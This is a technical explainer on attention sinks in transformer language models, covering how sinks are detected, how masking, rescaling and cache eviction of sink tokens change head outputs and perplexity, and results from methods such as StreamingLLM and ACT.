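# Suppressing or redistributing attention to sink tokens at inference time, and what it does to model behaviour

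## What is an attention sink, and how can it be changed while a model runs?

An attention sink is a token that receives far more attention from many positions in a transformer than its content warrants. Transformers are the neural networks behind nearly all current language models and many image models, and they use attention to move information between parts of the input. In a language model, the sink is usually the first token, which is often a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) marker. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named the phenomenon in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. A model computes its attention weights anew for each input, so an experimenter can change them while the model runs, without retraining it, and observe how its behaviour changes.

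### Attention in brief

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. Image models do the same with small square patches of the image. These vectors, called hidden states, pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Every block adds its output to the existing vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write this as: new state = old state + block(normalised old state). The running sum is called the residual stream. Because blocks only add to it, whatever one block adds stays for all later blocks unless one of them adds the opposite.

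An attention block contains several heads working side by side. At each position a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of one position's query with the key of every position it may see, and divides by the square root of the vectors' length. The result is a score, or logit, zⱼ for each position j. (In a model that writes from left to right, a position sees only itself and what came before.) The softmax function turns the logits into attention weights:

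aⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The weights are all positive and sum to one. The head's output is the weighted average of the value vectors, Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, which a final matrix maps back to the width of the residual stream. Each token's contribution therefore depends on both its weight and its value vector, so a token with a value vector close to zero can take nearly all of a head's attention and contribute almost nothing.

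### Finding the sinks

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, treats the mismatch between a token's large share of attention and its small content as the essential property of a sink, so high attention alone is not enough. By that standard, the sinks in language models are first tokens, delimiters and words of little meaning, and those in image models are patches of plain background.

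In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) score each head by the average attention weight that the first token receives from all positions, and count it as a sink head if the score exceeds 0.3. On natural text 64 tokens long, 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B exceed this threshold, as do 97% in Mistral-7B and 77% in the older GPT2-XL. The meaning of the text matters little, since 91% of LLaMA3-8B's heads still exceeded the threshold on random tokens. When the input was one token repeated over and over, none did, because identical tokens at the start end up with identical hidden states and split the attention among them. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled reason for setting the threshold at 0.3.

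*Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the calibration method ACT, defines sinks relative to the average share of attention. In a text of N tokens, that average is 1/N, and a token counts as a sink if it gets more than five times as much. Sinks identified this way can occur well beyond the first token. Across 18 datasets, 48% of them were start markers, 29% were full stops and 19% were line breaks.

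The two rules can disagree widely. Five times the average is 31% of the attention in a 16-token text, close to the fixed threshold of 0.3, but only 0.5% in a 1,000-token text. Su and colleagues report a version of the relative rule with the multiple set at 1,000, which no token can satisfy in a text shorter than 1,000 tokens. Others rank tokens and take the top few. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, do this separately for each head and each step of an image generator, where the sinks move about. Their strongest sinks, in a middle layer, drew about 9.5% of the attention, which is below the fixed threshold but far above the average in a sequence of several thousand tokens. A claim that a model has many sinks, or none, therefore means little unless it includes the rule used to identify them.

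### Why the attention has to go somewhere

A head's softmax weights must sum to one, even when the text contains nothing the head responds to. For example, a head that responds to an earlier opening bracket must still put its weight somewhere in a sentence with no brackets. If the weight falls on ordinary words, the head adds a useless mixture of their values to the residual stream. Putting most of the weight on a token whose value vector is near zero avoids this, because the head then adds very little.

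Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that softmax models need sinks for one class of task, in which a model must produce an output at a trigger position and nothing elsewhere. To do well on such a task, a softmax model must attend strongly to a sink from every non-trigger position. In an experiment, a one-layer, one-head model put almost all its weight on the first position wherever there was no trigger, with hardly any variation over 1,000 test examples. The same model with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and does not force the weights to sum to one, solved the task about as well and formed no sink. Gu and colleagues also found no sinks in language models of up to a billion parameters trained with unnormalised sigmoid attention. These experiments are evidence against the data alone causing sinks, but the theorem covers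 a narrow task and does not establish what sinks do in a full language model.

Researchers understand fairly well why the first token gets large logits. It can attend only to itself, so its hidden state does not depend on the text that follows. From an early layer on, that hidden state contains massive activations, which are a few extremely large entries. According to Sun and colleagues, the normalisation step before each block then turns this state into a nearly constant vector, which the heads can use almost like a fixed parameter. Gu and colleagues found that in LLaMA3-8B the first token's key has a smaller norm than other keys, which by itself would lower its logits. But the key points in nearly the same direction as most queries, and this more than makes up for its smaller norm. The first token's value vector also has a small norm.

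### An idle dump, or a control on output

Researchers interpret the sink in two ways. Gu and colleagues see it as a bias in the keys that stores surplus attention and adds nothing to the values. On this view, a head that sends most of its attention to the sink is temporarily inactive.

The rival reading treats the sink as a regulator of how much the head writes. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, reach it by algebra. Let the sink take weight a and have a value vector of zero. Only the other tokens contribute to the output, and their weights sum to 1 − a. Divide those weights by 1 − a, so that they again sum to one, and call the resulting average of their values m. Then

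output = (1 − a) · m

and the factor 1 − a works as a volume control on m. Fu and colleagues show further that 1 − a equals σ(L − z), where z is the sink's logit, L is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other logits, and σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The volume goes up when the other tokens match the query well and down when they match it poorly. Some newer models have an explicit gate of this form built into each head. Sun and colleagues hold a related view, that sinks adjust the outputs of different heads and bias some heads towards nearby words.

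The equation is consistent with both readings, since it holds for any head whose sink has a zero value vector. The dispute is over whether the rest of the model relies on the changes in 1 − a. Suppose two heads both have an average sink score of 0.8. The first gives the sink 0.8 of its attention at every position, so 1 − a is constant and an engineer could fold it into the output matrix without changing the head's output. The second gives the sink all of its attention at four positions out of five and none at the fifth, and the head's function depends on that variation. The average sink score does not distinguish the two heads. Some sinks also have value vectors that are not small. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, call these broadcast sinks because they add nearly the same vector to many positions. Both readings would need some revision to account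 for them.

### What an experimenter can change

A routing intervention changes how much attention goes to the sink without changing the value vectors. The mildest form adds a number to the sink's logit before the softmax. Wu and Summa mask the sink by subtracting 10,000 from its logit, which makes its weight effectively zero. An experimenter can also move weight from the sink to other tokens. ACT multiplies the sink's weight by a factor β and distributes the difference among the non-sink tokens in proportion to their existing weights. Other schemes could favour particular tokens.

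Fast attention code often doesn't store the attention weights, so they can't be edited directly. *ZeroTuning* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a method that scales attention to the first token, gets around this by scaling that token's key or the queries. This gives less precise control because the effect depends on the logit's sign. Multiplying the key by 1.5 turns a logit of 4 into 6, which makes the sink's exponential about 7.4 times larger, but it turns a logit of −4 into −6, which makes the exponential about 7.4 times smaller. The same setting can therefore push different heads in opposite directions. Han and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply when the key factor was too large or too small, but was less sensitive to the factor when they scaled the weights.

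A value intervention leaves the attention weights alone and replaces the vector that the sink passes on. Wu and Summa replace it with zero, a mean vector, or points between the two. Fesser and colleagues also substitute the sink's value from a different input, or the value of an ordinary token, which tests whether the sink's particular content matters.

Head ablation replaces a head's whole output with zero or with an average output, so it removes the information the head takes from ordinary tokens as well as from the sink.

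Lastly, one can delete the token, either from the model's cache or from its input. A language model caches the keys and values of earlier tokens, and dropping the first token from the cache amounts to masking it in every head of every layer from then on. Xiao and colleagues found that an ordinary model had to keep several initial tokens in its cache to continue predicting long text stably, while a model they had trained with a dedicated sink token needed to keep only that one. Deleting the first token from the input moves the next token into first place, and the model may form its sink there, since the first token need not be a start marker to attract attention.

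### What renormalisation does to the other tokens

Most routing interventions have a side effect, which follows from the sum-to-one rule. Let the sink have weight a, and multiply that weight by g. The sink now has ga, the other tokens still have 1 − a between them, and the total is 1 − a + ga. To make the weights sum to one again, divide each of them by this total. The sink ends up with ga / (1 − a + ga), and every other weight has been multiplied by

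1 / (1 − a + ga)

Adding log g to the sink's logit gives exactly the same result, because exp(z + log g) = g · exp(z) and the softmax then divides by the new total. Han and colleagues derive the formula in this setting and point out that it preserves the proportions among the other tokens' weights. Those weights all grow when g is below one and all shrink when g is above one. Setting g = 0 is the same as masking the sink, which multiplies the other weights by 1 / (1 − a).

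The size of the effect depends on how much attention the sink had to begin with. The table gives the factor by which every non-sink weight changes.

| Change to the sink's weight before renormalisation | a = 0.02 | a = 0.80 | a = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it (g = 0) | 1.02 | 5.00 | 20.00 |
| Cut it to a tenth (g = 0.1) | 1.02 | 3.57 | 6.90 |
| Halve it (g = 0.5) | 1.01 | 1.67 | 1.90 |
| Double it (g = 2) | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

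Even completely removing a token that receives 2% of the attention has a barely noticeable effect. For a strong sink, cutting the weight to a tenth has a very different effect from cutting it to zero, so results from gentle scaling are of little use for predicting what masking will do.

The formula also shows that settings from different methods are not comparable. For a single sink with weight 0.8, ACT with β = 0.4 fixes the final weight at 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and multiplies the other weights by 3.4. Scaling by g = 0.4 and then renormalising leaves the sink with a weight of 0.62 and multiplies the others by only 1.9. To match ACT here, g would have to be about 0.12.

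### One head under each intervention

Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to a sink whose value vector is zero. The remaining 0.2 goes to two ordinary tokens, whose value vectors are simplified here to two entries each. Token A gets 0.15 and has the value (4, 0), and token B gets 0.05 and has the value (0, 4). The head's output is 0.15 × (4, 0) + 0.05 × (0, 4) = (0.6, 0.2).

Setting the sink's value to zero changes nothing, because it was already zero. Masking the sink and renormalising raises A's weight to 0.15 / 0.2 = 0.75 and B's to 0.25. The output becomes (3, 1), which points in the same direction as before but is five times as long. Ablating the head with zeros makes the output (0, 0).

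If the sink instead receives 0.95 of the attention, and A and B split the remaining 0.05 in the same three-to-one ratio, the head's normal output shrinks to (0.15, 0.05). Masking the sink still gives (3, 1), which is now twenty times the normal output. The next table adds a few other interventions.

| Intervention | Output, sink weight 0.80 | Output, sink weight 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.60, 0.20) | (0.15, 0.05) |
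| Set the sink's value to zero | (0.60, 0.20) | (0.15, 0.05) |
| Mask the sink, no renormalisation | (0.60, 0.20) | (0.15, 0.05) |
| Mask the sink and renormalise | (3.00, 1.00) | (3.00, 1.00) |
| Move all the sink's weight to token B | (0.60, 3.40) | (0.15, 3.85) |
| Give the sink an ordinary value, (2, 2) | (2.20, 1.80) | (2.05, 1.95) |
| Replace the head's output with zero | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

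A paper could describe nearly all of these interventions as removing or neutralising the sink, yet their effects range from no change to a twentyfold increase. In this head, the effect depends heavily on whether the code renormalises after masking, a detail that a methods section could easily omit. Moving the weight to a chosen token changes both the direction and the length of the output.

Masking with renormalisation also gives (3, 1) in both columns, so the two heads now write equally strongly, whereas one previously wrote four times as strongly as the other. If the regulator reading is right, the sink was there to produce that difference, and the mask has removed it.

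When the sink's value vector v is not zero, the head's normal output is av + (1 − a)m, where a is the attention weight on the sink and m is the average of the other tokens' value vectors, weighted by their renormalised attention. Masking the sink replaces this output with m, a change of a(m − v), while setting the sink's value to zero changes the output by −av. Masking therefore removes the sink's contribution and also scales up the contributions of the other tokens, and either effect could damage the model. Fesser and colleagues treat masking as a test of whether the model needs the route through the sink, and swap value vectors to learn what that route carries.

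## What breaks when the first-token sink is removed from a language model?

Removing the first-token sink from a trained language model often ruins its predictions, but the effect ranges from complete collapse to no measurable change, depending on the model and how the sink is removed. Most experimenters measure the damage by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model assigned to each actual next token. A perplexity of 5 is equivalent to an average uncertainty of five equally likely tokens.

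### Evicting the first tokens from the cache

The collapse first showed up as an engineering problem in saving memory. A chatbot's cache grows with every token until memory runs short. A sliding window limits the cache to the most recent tokens, dropping the oldest whenever a new one arrives. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao and colleagues found that this works only until the first token leaves the cache. With a window of 1,024 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a 65,000-token book.

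StreamingLLM fixes this by keeping the first four tokens permanently and sliding the window over the rest. A cache of the first four tokens and 1,020 recent ones takes the same memory as 1,024 recent tokens, and it brought the perplexity down to 5.40. StreamingLLM also numbers tokens by their place in the cache instead of in the text. If the cache holds tokens 0 to 3 and 6 to 8, they are treated as positions 0 to 6, so the distances between tokens never exceed the cache size. With this method, Llama-2 and three other model families stayed stable over 4 million tokens. MIT Han Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, a retrospective from August 2025, lists Hugging Face's main library and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM among the software that adopted it.

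To test whether the meaning of a book's opening words matters, Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens with line breaks. Perplexity was 5.60, almost as good as with the original words, so they concluded that the tokens' position matters more than their meaning. Line breaks are common sinks, which could weaken this conclusion, but this is less of a concern for the model they tested, because Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that Llama-2-13B has massive activations only at the starting token, whatever that token is.

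The replacement test shows that the model doesn't need the meaning of the opening text, but not whether it needs some fixed content that it produces itself at the first positions. The line breaks were in those positions when the model computed their keys and values, so they presumably acquired the usual sink vectors and kept the sink working.

A slower method of handling long text supports the same conclusion. It also discards old tokens, but recomputes all the keys and values in the window for each new token, so the oldest remaining token becomes the first in the model's input. Xiao and colleagues found that this method predicts text about as well as StreamingLLM, so losing the opening of the book does very little harm. Under plain eviction, the remaining keys and values were computed when another token was the sink, and apparently none of them can replace it.

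The collapse is worse in some models than in others. The next table gives perplexities on 400,000 tokens of books, with a total cache of 4,096 tokens for Llama-2-7B and 2,048 for the others.

| Model | No first tokens kept | One kept | Four kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |

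Falcon and Pythia get clearly worse without their first tokens but still predict text. Keeping one first token is enough for three of the four models, and only Llama-2-7B benefits from keeping four. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to how Llama-2 was trained. Its developers added a start marker to each paragraph before cutting the text into chunks, so chunks began with a more or less random token and the model never had a consistent first token to rely on.

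### Erasing the massive activations

Experimenters can also disrupt the sink by erasing the massive activations in its hidden state that cause it. Llama-2-7B has at most four of these in a given text, two at fixed entries of the first token's vector and two at the same entries of the vector for the first full stop or line break. The largest is around 2,600, while the median entry has a magnitude of about 0.2. Sun, Chen and colleagues overwrote these activations at the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the computation run as normal.

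| Massive activations | Llama-2-7B, perplexity | Llama-2-7B, accuracy | Llama-2-13B, perplexity | Llama-2-13B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

The perplexities are for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the accuracies are averages over five question-answering benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks offer two answers per question and the others mostly offer four, so guessing would score about 40%. Zeroing the activations therefore reduced both models to guessing. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations, with magnitudes near the median, did no harm.

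The third row is more informative. Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced the massive activations with means from 100 other texts, so the new values contained nothing about the text being processed, and the models worked as well as before. Zeroing had therefore removed a constant that the models relied on. Sun, Chen and colleagues describe massive activations as biases, which are fixed terms in the computation that don't depend on the input. The experiment doesn't show which use of the constant matters, because the first token's key and value both derive from its hidden state. Erasing the activations changes both how much attention the token attracts and what it passes on.

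These results come from two closely related models. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on a much wider range of models, this time with the BOS marker in place. The table below gives some of their WikiText perplexities.

| Model | Left alone | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 2.62 × 10⁷ |
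| Llama-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Setting the activations to their mean left every perplexity in this table unchanged to two decimal places, but the effects of zeroing them differed across models by more than twenty orders of magnitude. Zeroing barely affected GPT-2 and Phi-2. Owen and colleagues could not find a property that reliably separates the models that degrade from those that don't. Models whose massive activations rise sharply in the first few layers and then stay flat tend to degrade most, but Gemma-7B does not fit this pattern and degrades more than any other.

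In OPT and Phi-2, the massive activations build up gradually over many layers, and the experimenters zeroed them only where they first appeared. Later layers may have built them up again, so perplexity alone doesn't show whether either model can do without a sink.

Sinks can also exist without massive activations. Owen and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama-style model with its normalisation layers replaced by a different operation, which cut the largest activation from 1,416 to 47. Attention still concentrated on a few tokens, though less strongly. Erasing massive activations is therefore an indirect way to remove a sink, and its effect on attention has to be measured separately.

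### Over-mixing and the missing start marker

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) offer a reason why a model might need attention sinks in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*. Attention in each layer mixes every token's vector with those of earlier tokens. Over many layers, or over a long text, this averaging can make the vectors so alike that the model can no longer tell the tokens apart. They call this over-mixing, and argue that sinks limit it by letting heads mix less.

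Their mathematical argument concerns how far a small change travels. Take the starting vector of token i, change it slightly, and ask how much the vector of token j changes after L layers. They prove an upper bound:

sensitivity ≤ Cᴸ × Σ (α₁ · α₂ · … · α_L)

Here C limits how much any one layer can amplify a change. The sum runs over all the routes the change can take from token i to token j, and each route contributes the product of the attention weights along it, summed over heads. The residual stream adds an extra term for a change that stays at the same token. A route with three hops between ordinary tokens, each with a weight of 0.5, contributes 0.125. If a sink takes 0.8 of the attention at every step and the other weights shrink in proportion, each hop has a weight of 0.1 and the route contributes 0.001.

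Barbero and colleagues also measured sensitivity directly, because a lower ceiling does not prove that the actual sensitivity is lower. They changed a single word in a passage given to Gemma 7B (for instance "greatest" to "best") and recorded how much every token's vector moved at every layer, with and without the BOS marker at the start. Without BOS, the change spread much further and the attention patterns were visibly smoother. They show these results in heat maps and give no single summary number.

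The over-mixing account predicts this, but a model malfunctioning for some other reason might show it too. Owen and colleagues found that leaving out BOS worsens perplexity in every Gemma model they tested, and that Gemma-7B's massive activations disappear without it. A better comparison would use a model that predicts equally well with and without its sink.

Two findings that don't involve removing the sink also fit the account. Barbero and colleagues trained small models on the same number of tokens but with different context lengths. Models trained with 128-token contexts formed almost no sinks, while those trained with longer contexts formed many more, at similar validation loss. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that give the first token more than 0.8 of their attention on average rises from 46% in the 8B model to 73% in the 70B and 78% in the 405B. Longer contexts and greater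 depth both increase mixing. However, the Llama models differ in width as well as depth, and a correlation with size is also consistent with other explanations.

The same paper has probably the cleanest evidence on removal. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters that differed in how the training text used BOS, and tested each with and without BOS. The sink rate below is the share of heads that count as sink heads under Gu and colleagues' threshold of 0.3. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity.

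| Training text | Tested with BOS: sink rate, loss | Tested without BOS: sink rate, loss |
|---|---|---|
| BOS always in first place | 90.84%, 2.69 | 0.05%, 7.56 |
| No separate BOS marker | 65.10%, 2.69 | 65.15%, 2.70 |
| BOS before each document, attention confined to the document | 83.33%, 2.67 | 50.24%, 2.68 |

In the first row, omitting the BOS marker removes the sink and raises perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900. In the second, the model uses whatever token comes first as its sink, so the marker makes no difference. Its developers marked document boundaries with an end-of-text token, which served as the BOS marker in the test. All three models predict equally well under the conditions they trained for, so relying on one particular token brought no visible benefit in loss, and it made the first model fragile.

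In the third row, the first-token sink rate falls by 33 percentage points without BOS, yet the loss rises by only 0.01. This counts against any claim that a model needs as much sink as it normally has, although the measurement covers only the first position, so some of the attention may have moved to later sinks.

Larger models differ in similar ways. *House of Cards* (2024), a study of massive activations and the weights behind them, reports that Mistral-7B's massive activations appear at the first full stop when BOS is absent, and at BOS when it starts the input. In Llama-2, they appear at the starting position whether or not the token there is BOS. Deleting BOS can therefore remove the sink, move it, or leave it in the same position on a different token, and experimenters have to check which of these happened before interpreting the damage.

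### Editing what causes the sink

One can also disable the parts of the model that direct attention to the first token, instead of deleting the token or overwriting its hidden state. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces these parts in the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. GPT-2 adds a learned vector to each token to mark its position, and each attention head adds a fixed vector, the query bias, to every query. In the dot product of a query and a key, the query bias contributes a term that depends only on the token being attended to, so it raises or lowers that token's logit by the same amount whichever token is attending.

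This term is exceptionally large for the first token. The first layer's feed-forward block turns the position-1 vector into one with three massive entries, which the key matrices of later layers map into the direction of the query bias. Ran-Milo and colleagues tested each step of this mechanism on 300 passages of ordinary prose, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens. They measured the average attention that tokens in the second half of each passage gave to the first position in the middle and later layers.

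| Edit | Attention to first position | Share of normal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 | 44.7% |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 | 3.0% |
| Swap the processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 | 6.2% |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 0.283 | 50.3% |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 | 17.5% |
| Zero the key-matrix columns for the three massive entries | 0.367 | 65.2% |
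| Control: zero three random key-matrix columns | 0.563 | 100.0% |
| Control: swap the raw position signals | 0.557 | 99.0% |
| Control: zero the first token's word vector | 0.561 | 99.7% |

The controls are good evidence that this circuit produces the sink, which does not depend on the first token's identity or on three columns chosen at random. Some edits, such as removing GPT-2's feed-forward blocks, disrupt far more than the sink. But replacing one position vector is a small change, and it removes 97% of the attention to the first position.

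Ran-Milo and colleagues measured only attention, not loss or output quality, and they make no claim about what the sink is good for. Their table still helps interpret the tests by Owen and colleagues, in which zeroing the massive activations had little effect on GPT-2's predictions. Removing the massive entries from the key computation leaves about two thirds of the attention to the first position in place. If zeroing the activations themselves acts similarly, GPT-2's predictions may have held up because most of its sink remained.

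They also point out that none of these parts is essential to sinks in general. Many models have no query bias, and others form sinks without position vectors or feed-forward blocks. An edit that removes the sink from GPT-2 may therefore target a part that Llama doesn't have.

Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, intervene more gently, before the sink has formed. They stack the hidden states of all the tokens in a prompt into a matrix, subtract the average hidden state, and break the result down into independent directions of variation, each with a singular value that gives its strength. From training prompts, they learn which pattern of singular values distinguishes states close to forming a sink from states further away. For one model, the pattern instead distinguishes prompts with strong later sinks from prompts with weak ones. The intervention shifts up to 32 of the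 largest singular values along this pattern while preserving the directions, the average and the total variation. It happens after a layer has computed its attention, so it can affect only later layers.

Any disturbance of the hidden states might alter later attention, so Yang and Song compared the learned pattern with 64 random patterns, scaled to change the hidden states by the same amount. They report how much later sink strength differs between pushing the hidden states along the pattern and pushing them against it.

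- In Qwen2.5, with changes of 5% of the size of the hidden states, the difference was −0.008 (p = 0.03). At 10% it was −0.017.
- In GLM-Z1 it was −0.015 for changes of 2.5%, and 95% of the random patterns fell between −0.012 and +0.009.
- In GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, the learned pattern strengthened the sink. The difference was +0.056 on average and positive for all 30 test prompts, but the random patterns ranged from −0.055 to +0.055.

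These effects are small, and the GPT-OSS result lies only just outside the random range. Suppression was stronger in some GLM-Z1 prompts, reaching −0.175 where the sink was still at least eight layers away and the edit was largest. Yang and Song found that subgroup after the fact and treat it only as a sign that the effect varies. In Qwen2.5 they also traced the mechanism into the next layer, where attention to the first position was lower by 0.021. This drop closely tracked a weaker match between the queries and the first token's key.

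For GPT-OSS, Yang and Song also measured how much the output changed using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions over the next token are identical. The average was 0.011, about the same as for the random patterns. This is a mild change, but the edit strengthened the sink in GPT-OSS, so the result provides little evidence about the effects of suppression. Yang and Song acknowledge that larger edits can cause wider damage and that even matched edits may push the hidden states outside the range the model normally produces.

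### From collapse to function

Removing the sink subtracts its contribution to each head's output and, through renormalisation, also enlarges what the head takes from the other tokens. Xiao and colleagues attribute the model's collapse to the loss of a large part of the softmax denominator. The enlarged outputs enter the residual stream, so every later layer receives hidden states unlike any in its training. The collapse alone therefore doesn't show that the sink supplies information the model needs.

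The size of the perplexities supports the view that the edit disrupts the model's computation rather than only removing information. A model that had only lost information could still treat every token as equally likely, which would give a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, at most a few hundred thousand in these models. Gemma-7B reached 10²⁴ after its massive activations were zeroed, and Mistral-7B reached 26 million. To reach perplexities this high, a model has to give the correct tokens almost no probability and favour wrong ones.

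Xiao and colleagues also have evidence that the size of the collapse depends on how the model was trained. They trained three 160-million-parameter models on the same data. One was ordinary, one had a dedicated sink token at the start of every training sample, and one had an extra 1 in the softmax denominator, which works like a permanent token with a key and value of zero. With the first four tokens kept in the cache, all three had a perplexity of about 18. With none of them kept, perplexity rose to 28 in the ordinary model, 1,235 in the one with the dedicated token, and 29,214 in the one with the extra denominator term. Because the models predicted about equally well with the first tokens in place, these large differences suggest that the size of the collapse doesn't measure how much useful information a sink holds.

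The last of those figures is also a problem for the simplest version of the idle-dump reading. The extra term gave every head a place to put spare attention that eviction could not remove, yet the model still collapsed. Perhaps the fixed term was too small to matter next to the other exponentials, or perhaps the model used its first tokens for something besides spare attention. The experiment, which covered one small model and one book, cannot show which explanation is right.

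The sink can still be indispensable even if it carries no information about the text. Tests that set massive activations to their mean suggest that much of what these models need from the sink is a constant. There is also a proof that softmax models need sinks for certain tasks. But the sigmoid-attention models of Gu and colleagues formed no sinks, so a language model of modest size can learn to work without one if it has never depended on one.

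## Does moving attention off later sinks raise accuracy?

Moving attention off later sinks can raise accuracy, but the average gains are mostly small, and a second group found both a large gain and a large loss. The main evidence comes from Yu and colleagues' Attention Calibration Technique (ACT), which reduces attention to sinks after the first token in selected heads and spreads it over the other tokens.

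### Where later sinks occur

Yu and colleagues looked for sinks in Llama-2-7B-chat, using 100 texts from each of 18 datasets. They recorded about 3.36 million cases of a token receiving more than five times the average attention. That is nearly 1,900 per text, so they must have counted each head separately. Nearly all of these tokens were start markers, full stops or line breaks, but 1.9% were colons and 1.3% were the word "Answer".

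Some of these sinks, namely line breaks, the colon and the word "Answer", come from the test format, because the multiple-choice prompts put each option on its own line and end with "Answer:". Line breaks would probably make up a smaller share of the sinks in ordinary prose.

The sinks appeared mostly in the middle layers. The first two layers spread attention more evenly, and the last layer concentrated on nearby tokens.

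Separate evidence suggests that later sinks are real. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, broke the signals inside a model into components ordered by singular value and found that the weakest components cause attention sinking. Tokens that draw attention from many others have large projections on these components, so Cancedda considers them likely additional sinks. This fits the massive activations that Sun, Chen and colleagues found at the first full stop or line break in Llama-2-7B. However, ACT's threshold is much looser than either criterion, especially in long prompts.

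### How ACT works

ACT first chooses its heads, using labelled examples, and then edits those heads on every new input.

1. For each type of task, such as multiple-choice questions, take up to 1,000 labelled examples from each dataset. Apply steps 2 to 4 to one head at a time and keep the heads where this raises accuracy.
2. In each chosen head, average the attention that every token receives. Any token above the five-times threshold is a sink.
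3. Multiply the attention to each later sink by β, which is normally 0.4.
4. Share out the freed attention among the non-sink tokens in proportion to the attention they already have.

Yu and colleagues leave out the first two layers and the last one because their attention patterns differ.

The published formulas contain two errors. The formula for step 2 adds up the attention a token gives out instead of the attention it receives. Attention given out always sums to one, so the formula would label the first fifth of every text as sinks, regardless of the head's attention pattern. Yu and colleagues must have meant the average attention received.

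The other slip is a reversed sign in step 4. Write A for a weight before the cut and Â for the same weight after it. The freed attention F is the sum of A − Â over the sinks, and each non-sink token t should end up with

Âₜ = Aₜ + F × Aₜ / R

where R is the total attention on non-sink tokens. The published version has Â − A in place of A − Â. That difference is negative whenever β is below one, so the formula would take attention away from the other tokens too, and the weights would no longer sum to one, as Yu and colleagues intend.

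The formulas also don't make clear whether the first token is exempt from the cut in step 3. It belongs to the set of sinks in most heads, but Yu and colleagues describe the cut as applying to sinks "located in later tokens", and Han and colleagues, who reran ACT, also say it acts only on sinks after the first token. The first token therefore almost certainly keeps its weight. It may also receive a share of the freed attention, depending on whether the code counts it as a sink in step 4.

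Suppose a head gives 0.70 of its attention to the first token, 0.10 to a full stop and 0.20 to all the other words together. With β = 0.4, the full stop's share drops to 0.04, which frees 0.06.

| Version of the edit | First token | Full stop | Other words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| First token exempt, gets no share | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| First token exempt, gets a share | 0.747 | 0.04 | 0.213 | 1.00 |
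| First token cut as well | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| First token exempt, gets no share, sign as published | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.88 |

The version in the second row fits the published description best, since step 4 gives attention only to tokens outside the set of sinks. This version raises attention to the other words by 30%. If the first token also got a share, it would receive 78% of the freed attention, and attention to the other words would rise by only 7%.

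If both sinks have value vectors of zero, ACT only scales this head's output up by 30%, and that scaling alone could raise accuracy.

### Testing one head at a time

Before building the full method, Yu and colleagues applied the edit to one head of Llama-2-7B-chat at a time and measured accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. Accuracy rose in more than 76.8% of cases and fell by at most 0.39 percentage points in the others. On their project page, they conclude that later sinks in most heads hurt the model's performance.

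The 76.8% is weaker evidence than it looks, because every head was tested on the same questions. If the model is close to switching between a right and a wrong answer on a few questions, many different small edits could change those answers in the same way, and the results for hundreds of heads would largely repeat one another. The full method, which edits all the chosen heads together, also raised accuracy on this benchmark only slightly, from 46.50% to 46.82%.

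On other tasks, editing more heads does increase the gain somewhat. Across two classification and two multiple-choice datasets, editing 40% of the chosen heads raised average accuracy by 1.8 points, editing 60% raised it by 1.3, and editing all of them raised it by 2.3.

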